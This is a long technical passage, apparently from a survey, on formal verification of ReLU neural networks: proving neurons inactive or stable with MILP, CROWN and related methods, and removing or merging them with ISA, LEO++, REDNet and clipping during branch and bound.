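Interval arithmetic sometimes gives a tighter limit than CROWN. With the same q as before, a neuron with z = −q − 0.5 has a true maximum of −0.5. Interval arithmetic gives this value because it uses 0 as the lower limit of q. CROWN's lower line with slope 1 allows values of q down to −1, which gives an upper limit of 0.5 for z. A verifier can run both methods and keep the smaller upper limit, which is still valid.

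The MILP solver needs one yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron below the one it is testing, so its running time can grow exponentially with their number. Tighter layer bounds reduce that number. When Tjeng and colleagues computed one digit classifier's layer bounds over all possible images instead of the box around each test image, the mean solving time for the final verification problem rose from 0.08 to 56.47 seconds.

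A verifier can combine methods. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the α,β-CROWN team used MILP to tighten the bounds of as many neurons as time allowed and α-CROWN for the rest. The team skipped linear programming because α-CROWN can be tighter.

The number of unstable neurons limits how many inactive ones a verifier can have missed. In the largest digit classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues give counts, with 48,064 ReLUs, interval arithmetic and linear programming left an average of 312 neurons unstable at a radius of 0.1. They therefore missed at most 312 inactive neurons on average, and possibly far fewer. Another of their networks had 298 unstable neurons out of 500, but none of these was inactive, because the network has only one hidden layer and interval arithmetic is exact there.

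### Proving and disproving inactivity

Zhong and colleagues proved that deciding whether a neuron is stable is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, every method that is fast on all networks must therefore misjudge some neurons, which for a sound method means missing some stable ones. But this result concerns the worst case. Testing a neuron involves only the layers below it, and only the unstable neurons in those layers need a yes-or-no variable. If those layers have few unstable neurons, the test can be quick even in a large network. Finding every inactive neuron is harder because it includes testing neurons in the deepest layers.

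Testing sample inputs can show that a neuron is not inactive, by finding one that turns it on, but it cannot prove that a neuron is inactive, because the box contains infinitely many inputs. Random samples can easily miss the inputs that turn a neuron on. The earlier neuron with weights (0.6, −0.8) and bias −0.5 turns on only in a triangle at one corner of the box of radius 0.4 around (0, 0), which covers about 0.6% of the box. A hundred random inputs would all miss this triangle about 56% of the time. With hundreds of input dimensions, a region near one corner can be a far smaller fraction of the box.

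A directed search does better but can also fail. For one digit classifier at a radius of 0.4, Tjeng and colleagues found a misclassified input in the box for 39.22% of test images with a strong gradient-based attack, and for 48.98% with their exact solver. This experiment concerned the network's output, but searching for an input that turns on a hidden neuron is the same kind of problem.

Serra and colleagues labelled a neuron stable if it never changed state on the training images, then checked those labels on the test images. Of the neurons labelled stable, 1.16% changed state on digits, 0.60% on CIFAR-10 and 1.19% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes. These figures are lower limits on the error, because images outside both sets could make more of these neurons change state.

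### Finding every stable neuron at once

The obvious exact approach solves two MILPs per neuron, one for the largest pre-activation and one for the smallest. Serra and colleagues noticed that the MILPs for neurons in the same layer have the same constraints and differ only in their objectives. Their algorithm, ISA ("identifying stable activations"), uses a single MILP for the whole network.

ISA keeps two lists, one of neurons that no known input has turned on and one of neurons that no known input has turned off. It builds the starting lists from the training set, then solves a MILP to find an input that switches as many listed neurons as possible to the state not yet observed for them. Each input found this way removes those neurons from the lists. If the solver proves that no input can switch any of the remaining neurons, those on the first list are inactive and those on the second are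 active.

In the four-ReLU example, the input (1, 0) turns neurons 1 and 2 on, and (−1, 0) turns neurons 3 and 4 on. After these two inputs, each first-layer neuron has been both on and off, so only the second-layer neuron, which was off both times, is still on one of ISA's lists. The solver proves that no input turns it on, so it is inactive.

Each round either shortens the lists or ends the search, so a network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds. ISA updates the lists while the solver runs, so it needs only one solver call. It also runs the network on inputs from the solver's linear relaxations, which often removes more neurons from the lists. In the MILP encoding, a neuron with a pre-activation of exactly zero can count as on, so ISA may miss an inactive neuron whose maximum pre-activation is exactly zero. This should be rare in trained networks.

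The published speed-ups for ISA vary. The conference abstract by Serra and colleagues gives a median of 183 times, and their earlier abstract gives 21. In the final paper, the median is 183 only for CIFAR-10, and it is 137 for CIFAR-100 and 83 for digits (81 in the supplement). The final paper's figures are the ones to use, because the earlier abstract doesn't name a dataset for its 21. All of these speed-ups are relative to the group's own 2020 method, which solved separate problems for individual neurons, often only approximately.

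ISA is still limited to small networks. Serra and colleagues trained five networks to classify digits for each setting and stopped each search after three hours. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the search took about 3 to 4 seconds on average. With two layers of 800 neurons, it took between 38 seconds and about 22 minutes, depending on the L1 penalty, and every run finished. With five layers of 100 neurons, 8 of the 20 runs reached the time limit, and the rest took roughly 20 minutes to an hour on average. The five-layer networks have only 500 hidden neurons, compared with 1,600 in the wide ones, so depth seems to affect search time more than the number of neurons does.

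These searches covered every possible image with pixel values from 0 to 1, not just a small box around one image. Restricting the inputs can speed up the search. When Serra and colleagues allowed only digit images whose total brightness was in the range seen in the data, the search was faster in 69.6% of cases, and the geometric mean of the running times fell by 17.7%.

A neuron that is off for every possible image is also off in every box of valid images, so a verifier can reuse the result of one slow search over all images in many robustness proofs. But few neurons may be off for every image. Serra and colleagues again found none to remove in digit classifiers trained without an L1 penalty.

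## How is an inactive neuron removed without changing the network's output?

Once a verifier has proved that a neuron is inactive over the box, it can delete the neuron by removing its row of the weight matrix, its bias, and its column of the next weight matrix.

### Deleting a row and a column

Suppose neuron j in hidden layer k is inactive. Row j of W_k and entry j of b_k produce its pre-activation, and column j of W_{k+1} holds the weights that multiply its output in the next layer. All three can go. The proof takes two lines:

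W_{k+1} h_k + b_{k+1} = Σ_i (column i of W_{k+1}) · (entry i of h_k) + b_{k+1}.

Entry j of h_k is 0 for every input in the box, so the sum is the same without its j-th term.

No other neuron in layer k uses row j, so every later layer receives the same numbers as before.

In the small network from the introduction, neuron 1 is inactive over the box of radius 1 around (1, 1). With semicolons between rows, the network is

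W₁ = [1 0; 1 1; 1 −1], b₁ = (−3, 1, 0), W₂ = [0 1 0; 2 0 1], and b₂ = (0, 0.5).

Deleting neuron 1 leaves

W₁ = [1 1; 1 −1], b₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = [1 0; 0 1], b₂ = (0, 0.5).

At the corner (2, 0), both networks give A a score of 3 and B a score of 2.5. At (5, 0), which is outside the box, neuron 1 turns on and outputs 2. Both networks then give A a score of 6, but the original gives B 9.5 and the reduced network gives B 5.5, so they produce different labels.

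Deleting an inactive neuron does not change any other neuron's value over the box, so a verifier can delete all the neurons proven inactive together. Deleting neurons from two neighbouring layers removes both rows and columns from the weight matrix between them, so if each layer loses half its neurons, the matrix loses three quarters of its entries.

A verifier that passes the network to a solver can get the same effect as deleting an inactive neuron by setting the neuron's output y = 0 in the solver's problem. Deletion reduces the computation needed to bound each case in branch and bound. It does not reduce the worst-case number of cases, because that number depends only on the unstable neurons.

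### When a whole layer is inactive

If every neuron in layer k is inactive, then h_k = 0 and the next layer's pre-activations equal b_{k+1} for every input in the box, so the outputs of all later layers are constant too. In the small network, changing the biases of neurons 2 and 3 to −5 would make all three neurons inactive, and the scores would be 0 for A and 0.5 for B throughout the box.

If a whole layer is inactive across the input box, the network's output is constant there, so the verifier can find the margin by running the network once on any input in the box. LEO++, the algorithm Serra and colleagues use to compress a network after their search has found its stable neurons, handles this case by computing the output for one arbitrary input and replacing the whole network with that constant. A constant output is harmless over a small box around one image, where the label should not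 change anyway, but over the box of all possible images it would mean that the classifier gives every image the same output.

### Why active neurons need merging

An active neuron's output varies with the input, so deleting its row and column would change the network's output. But its ReLU acts as the identity, so a program can combine the linear steps before and after it.

Removal is easiest when every neuron in a layer is stable. LEO++ sets the rows of the inactive neurons to zero, then multiplies the layer's incoming and outgoing weight matrices together, which eliminates the layer. If the layer also contains an unstable neuron, the layer's ReLUs have to stay. Replacing the active neurons with direct connections would then create links that skip a layer, which many verifiers do not accept.

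LEO++ keeps the layer and removes only the active neurons that it can express in terms of others. Suppose x₁ and x₂ range from −1 to 1 and three active neurons output

p = x₁ + 3, q = x₂ + 3, r = x₁ + x₂ + 3.

Then r = p + q − 3 throughout the box. LEO++ deletes r, adds r's outgoing weights to those of p and q, and adjusts the next layer's biases for the −3. In general, it keeps as many active neurons as the rank of their weight matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. (In the printed pseudocode, the line that deletes inactive neurons is inside the branch that merges active ones. A literal implementation would therefore keep the inactive neurons in any layer where no merge is possible. The accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

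Serra and colleagues tested LEO++ on digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. On networks trained with a moderate L1 penalty, it removed 18% of the neurons and 31% of the connections on average. These networks were 97.91% accurate, compared with 97.92% for networks trained without the penalty. The compressed networks give the same output as the originals for every image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

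### REDNet and the bias shift

Zhong and colleagues designed their reduction method, REDNet, as a preprocessing step for other verifiers. It merges active neurons in a different way, which they illustrate with a toy network. The network has two inputs between −1 and 1, five hidden ReLUs and two outputs. CROWN proves one ReLU inactive and three active. Call the outputs of the active neurons a₁, a₂ and a₃, and the output of the one unstable neuron s. Once the inactive neuron is gone, the network's outputs are

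v₁ = −a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − s and v₂ = a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + s.

Each active output is a linear formula in x₁ and x₂. Substituting these formulas gives

v₁ = (x₁ − x₂ + 1) − s and v₂ = (3x₁ + x₂ + 7) + s.

REDNet turns the two bracketed expressions into two new hidden neurons, which replace the three active ones. This works only if the new neurons are active as well. The second expression is at least 3 over the box, so its ReLU changes nothing. The first falls to −1 at (−1, 1), where a ReLU would cut it off at 0. REDNet therefore raises its bias by 1, so that it ranges from 0 to 4, and subtracts 1 again in the output:

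v₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ + 2) − 1 − s.

The paper mistakenly gives this formula for the second output. The network now has three hidden neurons instead of five, still arranged in ordinary layers. A lower bound on the new pre-activation determines the size of the shift. Any valid lower bound works, because a loose one only makes the shift larger.

REDNet needs one merged neuron for each neuron in the next layer, so merging saves the most when the next layer is small. It therefore starts at the last hidden layer, which usually feeds an output layer of about ten neurons, and works backwards. Residual networks have connections that skip layers, and REDNet uses shifted ReLUs to carry those values past a layer. It turns both residual and convolutional networks into plain fully connected networks.

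### How much REDNet helped

Zhong and colleagues tested REDNet in 2023 on 12 image classifiers with 1,536 to 286,820 ReLUs. They used 359 robustness properties and excluded any known to be false. The reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer ReLUs on average, and 95 times fewer in the best case. The smallest network shrank by a factor of 1.5 and the largest by a factor of 40. These counts combine deleted inactive neurons with merged active ones, so they do not show how many neurons were inactive.

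The smallest network, M_256x6, is a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. Using CROWN's bounds, REDNet reduced its 1,536 neurons to an average of 992 in 0.14 seconds. With α-CROWN's bounds, REDNet found dozens more stable neurons and reduced the network to 901, but took 3.10 seconds. On most of the other networks, α-CROWN removed only another 1% to 3% of the neurons left by CROWN, and on the largest it ran out of memory. Zhong and colleagues used CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

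They then ran the complete verifiers α,β-CROWN and VeriNet and the incomplete verifier PRIMA on the original and reduced networks. The table gives totals over all the networks tested with each verifier.

| Verifier | Time limit | Networks | Proved on originals | Proved on reduced networks | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 300 s | 12 | 335 | 346 | 1.52 |
| PRIMA | 2,000 s | 12 | 61 | 98 | 1.99 |
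| VeriNet | 300 s | 8 | 81 | 102 | 1.65 |

An exact reduction cannot make a false property true, and α,β-CROWN would eventually prove every true property on the original network too. It proved 11 more on the reduced network because it completed more of the search in 300 seconds. PRIMA spends much of its time refining the bounds of individual neurons, and it can complete more of this work before the time limit on smaller networks. It timed out on every property of the two original CIFAR-100 networks but proved 21 on the reduced versions.

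VeriNet proved 21 more properties, but 18 of them belong to two networks that it could not load in their original form. Those 18 came from converting the networks to a simpler format, which is useful but unrelated to inactive neurons. On the six networks VeriNet could already load, the total rose only from 81 to 84.

The speed-ups are also much smaller than the reductions in size. α,β-CROWN was only 2.5 times faster on the network that had shrunk by a factor of 40. Zhong and colleagues give several possible reasons. The time needed for bound propagation depends less on the number of hidden neurons in α,β-CROWN than in PRIMA. Convolutional layers can run faster than the fully connected layers that replace them. A different network structure can also lead the branching rule to split different neurons, which may make verification faster or slower.

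### When the deletion is unsound

The two-line proof requires the neuron to output zero for every input the verifier considers. If the neuron turns on for even one of them and is removed anyway, the verifier may "prove" a property the original network does not have.

**Neurons only observed to be off.** *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls a neuron "almost stable" if, for example, it has the same state on at least 99% of sampled inputs. Its method forces neurons that are almost always off to be always off, then removes them. This step is also called a bias shift, but unlike REDNet's it can change the network's output. As with Xiao and colleagues' pruning, a robustness proof for the simplified network does not carry over to the original.

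Even a neuron that is off on every sample may not be inactive. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) looked for stable neurons in networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each restricted to a small part of its input domain. They first proved as many neurons stable as they could with a mixed-integer solver, then ran 100,000 random inputs through the network. On average, about 5.1% of all neurons never changed state on these inputs but had not been proved stable. An exact verifier with a limit of four hours per query proved only a third of these stable (1.7% of all neurons). The rest either changed state for some input or could not be settled within the time limit.

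A neuron that is inactive over a box is inactive over every part of it, so branch and bound can reduce the network once and use the result for every subproblem. The reduced network may be wrong for a box that extends beyond the original box. For example, the small network without neuron 1 is exact for inputs from 0 to 2. On the box of radius 1 around (3, 1), where x₁ ranges from 2 to 4 and x₂ from 0 to 2, its margin is 2x₂ + 0.5. The minimum is 0.5, so the proof appears to succeed. But at (4, 0) neuron 1 is active, and the original network's margin is −1.5.

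In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) verified a neural network that controls a quadrotor, whose set of possible states changes from one time step to the next. To reuse one reduced network across time steps, they enlarged the set at four seconds by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for the enlarged set. For the remaining steps, the verifier used the reduced network whenever the current set lay inside the enlarged one, and the original network otherwise. It could use the reduced network 60% of the time.

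Zhong and colleagues proved that REDNet preserves a network's output in exact arithmetic, but they acknowledge that their program uses floating-point numbers. Suppose a neuron's true upper bound is 1 + 10⁻⁸ − 1 = 10⁻⁸. In single precision, 1 + 10⁻⁸ rounds to 1, so a program that adds from left to right gets u = 0 and wrongly labels the neuron inactive. The resulting change in the output is probably tiny, but a strict proof allows no change. A program can avoid this mistake by rounding up at every step of the upper-bound calculation. Merging carries an extra risk because it calculates new weights and rounds them, whereas deletion only leaves out terms that are exactly zero.

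In *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), a solver may replace a neuron's relaxation with y = 0 only if a dual certificate proves that z ≤ 0. The certificate is a set of multipliers that combines the solver's constraints into this bound, so another program can check it without repeating the optimisation.

### Removing a neuron that may turn on slightly

It is still possible to remove a neuron that sometimes turns on, as long as the next layer allows for every output the neuron could have had. Ladner and Althoff do this by replacing the next layer's fixed biases with intervals. (A journal published the final version of their paper in 2025.)

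At a radius of 2.1 around (1, 1), x₁ can reach 3.1 in the small network, so neuron 1 is no longer inactive. But its output is at most 0.1 and its weight in B's score is 2, so it adds at most 0.2 to that score. Removing the neuron and widening B's bias from 0.5 to the interval [0.5, 0.7] covers every possible contribution. This reduces the lower bound on the margin by at most 0.2 compared with dropping the neuron and leaving the bias at 0.5. As with any relaxation, a proof on the reduced network is valid for the original, but a failed proof doesn't show whether the property holds for the original.

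The method in Ladner and Althoff's *Specification-Driven Neural Network Reduction for Scalable Formal Verification* removes every ReLU neuron whose output stays within a tolerance δ of zero. With δ = 0, it removes only inactive neurons and the reduction is exact. It finds candidates by looking one layer ahead with interval arithmetic, which takes little computation, then propagates more precise sets, which take more computation, through the remaining neurons only. If the proof fails, it tries again with more neurons, and eventually with the original network. If it removes a whole layer, the method becomes plain interval arithmetic from that point.

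In ordinary ReLU layers, the tolerance lets the method remove few additional neurons. Ladner and Althoff tested a digit classifier with six layers of 200 ReLUs at a radius of 0.005. With a tolerance of δ = 0.0001, 56% of the neurons remained, and the method could still verify every image that it could verify on the original network. Raising δ to 0.1 removed only another 1% of the neurons, but cut the share of those images it could verify to 76%. Most of the removed neurons were completely off, so the method would have removed them at any tolerance. In a network of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs approach 0 without reaching it, the same increase in δ reduced the share of neurons left from 64% to 24%.

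The method can also merge neurons whose outputs are close to the same nonzero value. This works well for images, because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. On three convolutional ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, the method left about 10% of the neurons on average, but this figure doesn't show how many neurons were inactive either.

### Other kinds of redundant neurons

Lahav and Katz wanted to shrink networks for devices with little memory or computing power. They remove a neuron by replacing its ReLU with a linear function, which they can then combine with the linear steps around it. They give four criteria for when this is acceptable:

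- **Phase redundancy** means that the neuron is inactive or active over the whole input domain. Replacing its ReLU with zero or the identity is exact.
- **Forward redundancy** means that the neuron may switch on and off, but replacing it has no effect beyond a certain later layer. For example, if an unstable neuron feeds only into inactive neurons, and they stay inactive without it, the verifier can delete it too.
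- **Relaxed redundancy** means that a straight line is close enough to the ReLU. For limits l < 0 < u, the best line has a maximum error of −lu/(2(u − l)). Neuron 1 has limits of −4.1 and 0.1 at a radius of 2.1, so the error is about 0.049, roughly half the error from replacing the neuron with zero.
- **Result-preserving redundancy** means that the scores may change but the winning label does not. In one of their examples, removing a neuron changes the scores from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first label still wins.

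To prove forward or result-preserving redundancy, the verifier must compare two copies of the network, one with the neuron and one without. This can be as hard as the original robustness problem, so the comparison makes little sense as preprocessing for a single proof. Result-preserving neurons also have to be checked as a group, because removing any one of them may leave every label the same while removing two together changes some labels.

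On 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, about 4% of the neurons were inactive over the whole input domain, and another 0.2% were active throughout it. Relaxed redundancy raised the total to 4.9% at the most generous setting, with a bound of 525 on the output error. At a stricter setting, the total was 4.6% and the bound was 2.64. Lahav and Katz say that these error bounds are far from tight.

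Splitting the domain had a much larger effect. Lahav and Katz divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, giving 32,768 slices, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each. The mixed-integer solver alone found that an average of 67.3% of the neurons were always inactive or always active within a slice. On 50 randomly chosen slices, the full procedure removed an average of 82.5% of the neurons (70.2% phase-redundant and 12.3% result-preserving). About a fifth of the phase-redundant neurons were active, so on average more than half of each network's neurons were inactive. In some slices the procedure removed every ReLU, making the network linear, while in another it could remove only 58%.

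To use the simplified networks, a program finds the slice that contains the input and then runs the network for that slice. This makes each evaluation faster but requires storing thousands of networks. In their *Network Simplification* slides, Lahav and Katz doubt that the approach would work well for image recognition, which has far more inputs to split.

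## How far can one missed neuron loosen a linear relaxation?

Deleting a neuron that the verifier has already proved inactive changes a linear bound very little, and usually not at all. The inactive neurons that loosen the bound are the ones the verifier has failed to prove inactive.

### Neurons already proved inactive

Once a verifier has an upper bound u ≤ 0 on a neuron's pre-activation, the triangle relaxation and bound propagation both set the neuron's output to zero. Deleting its row and column therefore leaves the bound unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it reduces computation, which is where REDNet's speed-ups come from.

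The one exception is a linear program that keeps the limits l ≤ z ≤ u as constraints, as Salman and colleagues do. The constraint z ≤ u adds nothing if u came from the same triangles, but it may tighten the bound if u came from a stronger method. Deleting the neuron together with its limits removes this constraint.

Suppose, for example, that a mixed-integer solver has proved z ≤ −1 for the four-ReLU neuron z = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ − 3. An active neuron in the same layer outputs v = y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄ + 1, and the margin is 3.5 − v. The four outputs add up to at most 2, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5. A linear program that keeps z ≤ −1 finds this value, because the constraint limits the same sum. Without the constraint, the triangle relaxations allow a sum of 4 and the bound drops to −1.5. A verifier that deletes neurons after a computationally intensive proof should therefore keep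 the proved limit as a constraint on the remaining variables.

### What a missed neuron costs

Let the margin be 0.5 − y, where y is the output of the four-ReLU neuron. The neuron is inactive, so the true margin is 0.5 everywhere in the box. The relaxation's bound on the margin depends on the upper limit the verifier has computed for z. The lower limit is −3 in every row.

| Upper limit on z | Largest y allowed | Lower bound on the margin |
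|---|---|---|
| 5 (interval arithmetic) | 2.5 | −2 |
| 1 (CROWN, α-CROWN or a linear program) | 1 | −0.5 |
| −1 (exact) | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first row, y reaches only 2.5 because the first-layer triangles limit z to at most 1. At z = 1, the upper side of a triangle from −3 to 5 has height 5 × 4/8 = 2.5. Interval arithmetic alone would allow y = 5 and give a bound of −4.5. Proving the neuron inactive and deleting it restores the bound to 0.5.

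The general formula is short. Suppose a missed neuron is in the last hidden layer and its output enters the margin with weight −c, where c is positive. Take any point that the relaxation allows and set this neuron's y to 0. The new point satisfies all the constraints of the reduced network, because y appears nowhere else. Its margin is higher by c·y, and y is at most u. So

loss from the missed neuron ≤ c·u.

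The loss equals c·u if the relaxation lets z reach u at the point where the reduced network's margin is smallest, as in the second row of the table.

A missed neuron with a positive weight in the margin does not loosen the bound from a triangle relaxation, because the triangle already requires y ≥ 0. Bound propagation with a lower line of slope 1 can let y fall to l, which loosens the bound by up to the weight times |l|. CROWN uses that slope only when |l| is at most u, so the bound loosens by at most the weight times u. α-CROWN can avoid this loosening by setting the slope to 0.

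No fixed ceiling exists for u itself. Multiply the four incoming weights by K and change the bias to match, so that

z = K(y₁ + y₂ + y₃ + y₄) − 2K − 1.

The largest true value of y is −1 for every positive K, but the linear program returns 2K − 1. At K = 10 it returns 19, so the bound on the margin 0.5 − y falls to −18.5. Small errors also add up, so a hundred missed neurons, each with u = 0.05 and a weight of −0.1, could together loosen the bound by 0.5.

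### How the loss reaches later layers

A missed neuron deeper inside the network also affects the layer bounds of the neurons after it. Suppose y feeds a neuron in the third layer with pre-activation q = 2y − 0.4. Since y is actually always 0, q is always −0.4 and this neuron is inactive. But if the verifier allows y to be as large as 1, its upper limit on q is 1.6, so it misses this neuron as well. If the margin is 0.5 minus this neuron's output, the bound is −1.1. The verifier can also fail to recognize an active neuron. For example, a neuron with pre-activation 0.5 − y is always on, but its computed range is −0.5 to 0.5.

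In interval arithmetic, the missed neuron widens each range in the next layer by at most u times the absolute weight connecting them, and a ReLU never widens a range. Applied layer by layer, this means the neuron loosens the bound on the margin by at most u times a sum over all paths from the neuron to the margin, where each path contributes the product of its absolute weights. In a triangle relaxation, wider limits also tilt the upper sides of later triangles, so the sum is only a rough guide there.

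Salman and colleagues list this accumulation as one source of looseness in layer-by-layer relaxations and warn that it can be a problem in very deep or recurrent networks. The accumulation also means that one successful proof in an early layer can settle the state of several neurons in later layers.

### What branch and bound has to do

Splitting can recover the lost 0.5, but it takes extra computation. For the margin 0.5 − y, the relaxation gives −0.5. Suppose we first split the box on the sign of x₁ + x₂. In the half where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, neuron 1 is active and neuron 4 is inactive, so y₁ + y₄ = x₁ + x₂. Neurons 2 and 3 are still relaxed to triangles, which allow y₂ + y₃ = 2. Then z ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1, so z can still reach 1 at the corner (1, 1). The other half is a mirror image, so the first split leaves the bound at −0.5.

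Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ as well removes the last triangles from the first layer. If both signs are positive, the four outputs add up to 2x₁ and z ≤ −1. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other three cases, so the neuron is off and the margin is 0.5 in all four. Since the four cases cover the box, this also proves that the neuron is inactive everywhere in it.

This calculation assumes that the verifier updates its layer bounds after each split. If it fixes neurons 1 and 2 but keeps the old limits of −2 and 2 for neurons 3 and 4, it gets only z ≤ 0, as in the mixed-integer example. If it also keeps the old triangle for the second-layer neuron, from −3 to 1, that triangle allows y = 0.75 at z = 0, and the bound is −0.25. Each of the four cases then needs another split, on the second-layer neuron, which makes eight cases in all. Even with z ≤ −1, the old triangle gives a bound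 of 0, because its upper side has height 0.5 at z = −1.

Splitting on the missed neuron first is better but still wasteful. The off case gives a bound of 0.5 immediately. The on case contains no inputs, since the neuron never turns on, but the relaxation does not rule this case out because it allows z = 1. The bound there is −0.5, so the search has to split the empty case into four. The search therefore handles five cases in total, although the neuron contributes nothing to the network.

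### Proved off and assumed off

When the verifier fixes a neuron off in a branch, it sets y = 0, just as it does for a neuron proven inactive. But here it has only assumed that the neuron is inactive, so it must handle the on case elsewhere in the search. It should also keep the constraint z ≤ 0, which restricts the branch to the inputs where the assumption is true.

A small network from the appendix of *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, shows what can go wrong. The input x₁ ranges from −1 to 2 and x₂ from −2 to 1. Two hidden neurons have pre-activations

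z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7,

and the output is f = y₁ − y₂. The property to prove is f ≥ 0. Both neurons are unstable, with ranges of −2 to 22 and −13 to 5, and CROWN gives a lower bound of −19/6.

Fixing the first neuron off adds the constraint z₁ ≤ 0, which leaves only a small part of the box, near the edge x₂ = 1. The largest value of z₂ there is −3, at (1, 1), so the second neuron is off throughout the branch. Both outputs are then 0, so f = 0 and the branch is finished.

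The second neuron is off only because we assumed the first is off. At (2, 1), where the first neuron is on, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, so f = −1 and the property is false. If a verifier deleted the second neuron from the whole network, f would become y₁, which is never negative, and the verifier would wrongly conclude that the property holds. The worked example in the appendix covers only the branch where the first neuron is off.

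Bound propagation handles the constraint with a multiplier. If z ≤ 0 in a branch, then for any τ ≥ 0 the margin m is at least m + τz, so the verifier can bound m + τz instead and adjust τ to get the best bound. In the formulas from *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024), when there are no extra constraints, a neuron proved off passes a coefficient of 0 back to the layer below, and a neuron assumed off passes back −τ.

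Their method, BICCOS, also carries information from finished branches to unfinished ones. Suppose the verifier has proved the property in the branch where neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. Writing a = 1 for on and a = 0 for off gives the constraint a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1, which is valid in the rest of the search. BICCOS then tries to drop neurons from the constraint if the proof did not need them, because a constraint on fewer neurons excludes more cases.

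If the finished branch fixed only one neuron, and fixed it on, the constraint becomes a ≤ 0. The rest of the search can treat that neuron as off, even if some inputs in the box turn it on, because the verifier has already proved the property for those inputs. The verifier has not proved the neuron inactive, and the simplification is valid only for this property.

### Proving neurons stable during the search

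Verifiers often keep old layer bounds because recomputing them is slow. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Rerunning bound propagation for every layer can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, takes 0.3 seconds because it reuses the results of the first run.

The first run gives each neuron's pre-activation an upper and a lower bound that are linear in the inputs. When a branch fixes a neuron as inactive, its lower bound must be at most zero, which is a linear condition on the inputs. If the search splits the input box instead, the condition comes from the linear lower bound on the output margin, and the verifier can ignore inputs where that bound is positive.

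The method uses these conditions in two ways. **Relaxed clipping** uses a closed formula to shrink the box to the smallest one that contains every input satisfying a condition, then evaluates the stored formulas over the smaller box. **Complete clipping** takes one neuron at a time and maximises its stored upper formula over the part of the original box that satisfies the condition. With one condition, the program finds the best value of a single multiplier exactly by sorting at most n candidate values for a network with n inputs. With several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, and the resulting limit may be looser than the optimum but is always valid.

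In the two-neuron network, relaxed clipping shrinks the box to x₁ from −1 to 1 and x₂ from 5/7 to 1. The upper limit on z₂ falls from 5 to −19/7, or about −2.7, and complete clipping lowers it to the exact value of −3. Either is enough to prove the second neuron off in that branch. (The appendix gets a bound of only −2 on f after relaxed clipping, because it fixes the slope of the first neuron's lower line at 1. A slope of 0 gives f ≥ 0 and finishes the proof.)

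A general linear-programming solver could do the same job, but much more slowly. On one collision-avoidance problem, complete clipping took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial solver stopped after ten iterations. The average errors were similar, at 0.00085 for clipping and 0.0007 for the solver.

The table shows results for three benchmarks from the annual verification contest, all solved by splitting the inputs. The lsnc benchmark contains neural controllers, acasxu contains the collision-avoidance networks, and nn4sys contains networks for use in computer systems. The last column shows the version of relaxed clipping that splits each box before clipping the two halves.

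| Benchmark | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, complete clipping | Time, relaxed clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s | 98 s |
| acasxu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s | 150 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s | 1,166 s |

The 96% reduction on lsnc is the largest that Zhou and colleagues report, but it cut the running time by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the running time. With clipping, the verifier proved one more property on acasxu and the same number on the other two benchmarks. Clipping made more difference on harder problems. For a controller of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days, while relaxed clipping finished in about 58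 hours and complete clipping in about 22.

Image classifiers have too many inputs to split, so the search splits neurons instead. On the contest's CIFAR-100 networks, clipping raised the number of properties proved from 119 to 126, and the average number of subproblems per proved property fell from 1,536 to 153. Adding BICCOS raised the total to 131. At most 168 of the properties can be true, so up to 37 true properties remained unproved.

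Complete clipping is too slow to apply to every neuron, so the program ranks the unstable ones in each layer by a score. The main factor in the score is −lu/(u − l), the height of the triangle's upper side at z = 0. The other factor measures how strongly the neuron lowers the final bound, so the score resembles the loss formula c·u. On one CIFAR-10 network, clipping the top 20 neurons per layer reduced the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 4,462, with almost no change in time. Clipping all the unstable neurons reduced it to 1,882 but doubled the time, and the program timed out on one property that it had proved when clipping only the top 20.

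These experiments report only the number of subproblems, so they don't show how many neurons became inactive, how many became active, and how many only got tighter triangle relaxations.

### The limit on relaxing neurons one at a time

Better layer bounds help only up to a point. Salman and colleagues computed the best bounds that triangles can give for every neuron, then solved the final linear program exactly. For one adversarially trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, this method failed to prove robustness for 61.6% of the test images at a radius of 0.1. A faster method that propagates single lines failed for 71.3%. A mixed-integer solver with a one-hour limit failed for 34.4%, so at least 27% of the images were robust but could not be proved so with the best triangles.

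They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also proved that taking the Lagrangian dual of the exact problem gives the same bound. The barrier matters much less for networks trained to have good relaxed bounds. For one such network of the same size, the best triangles failed for 17.2% of images and the exact solver for 14.5%. Both missed inactive neurons and neurons that actually switch on and off in the box contribute to the gap, and none of these figures separates the two.

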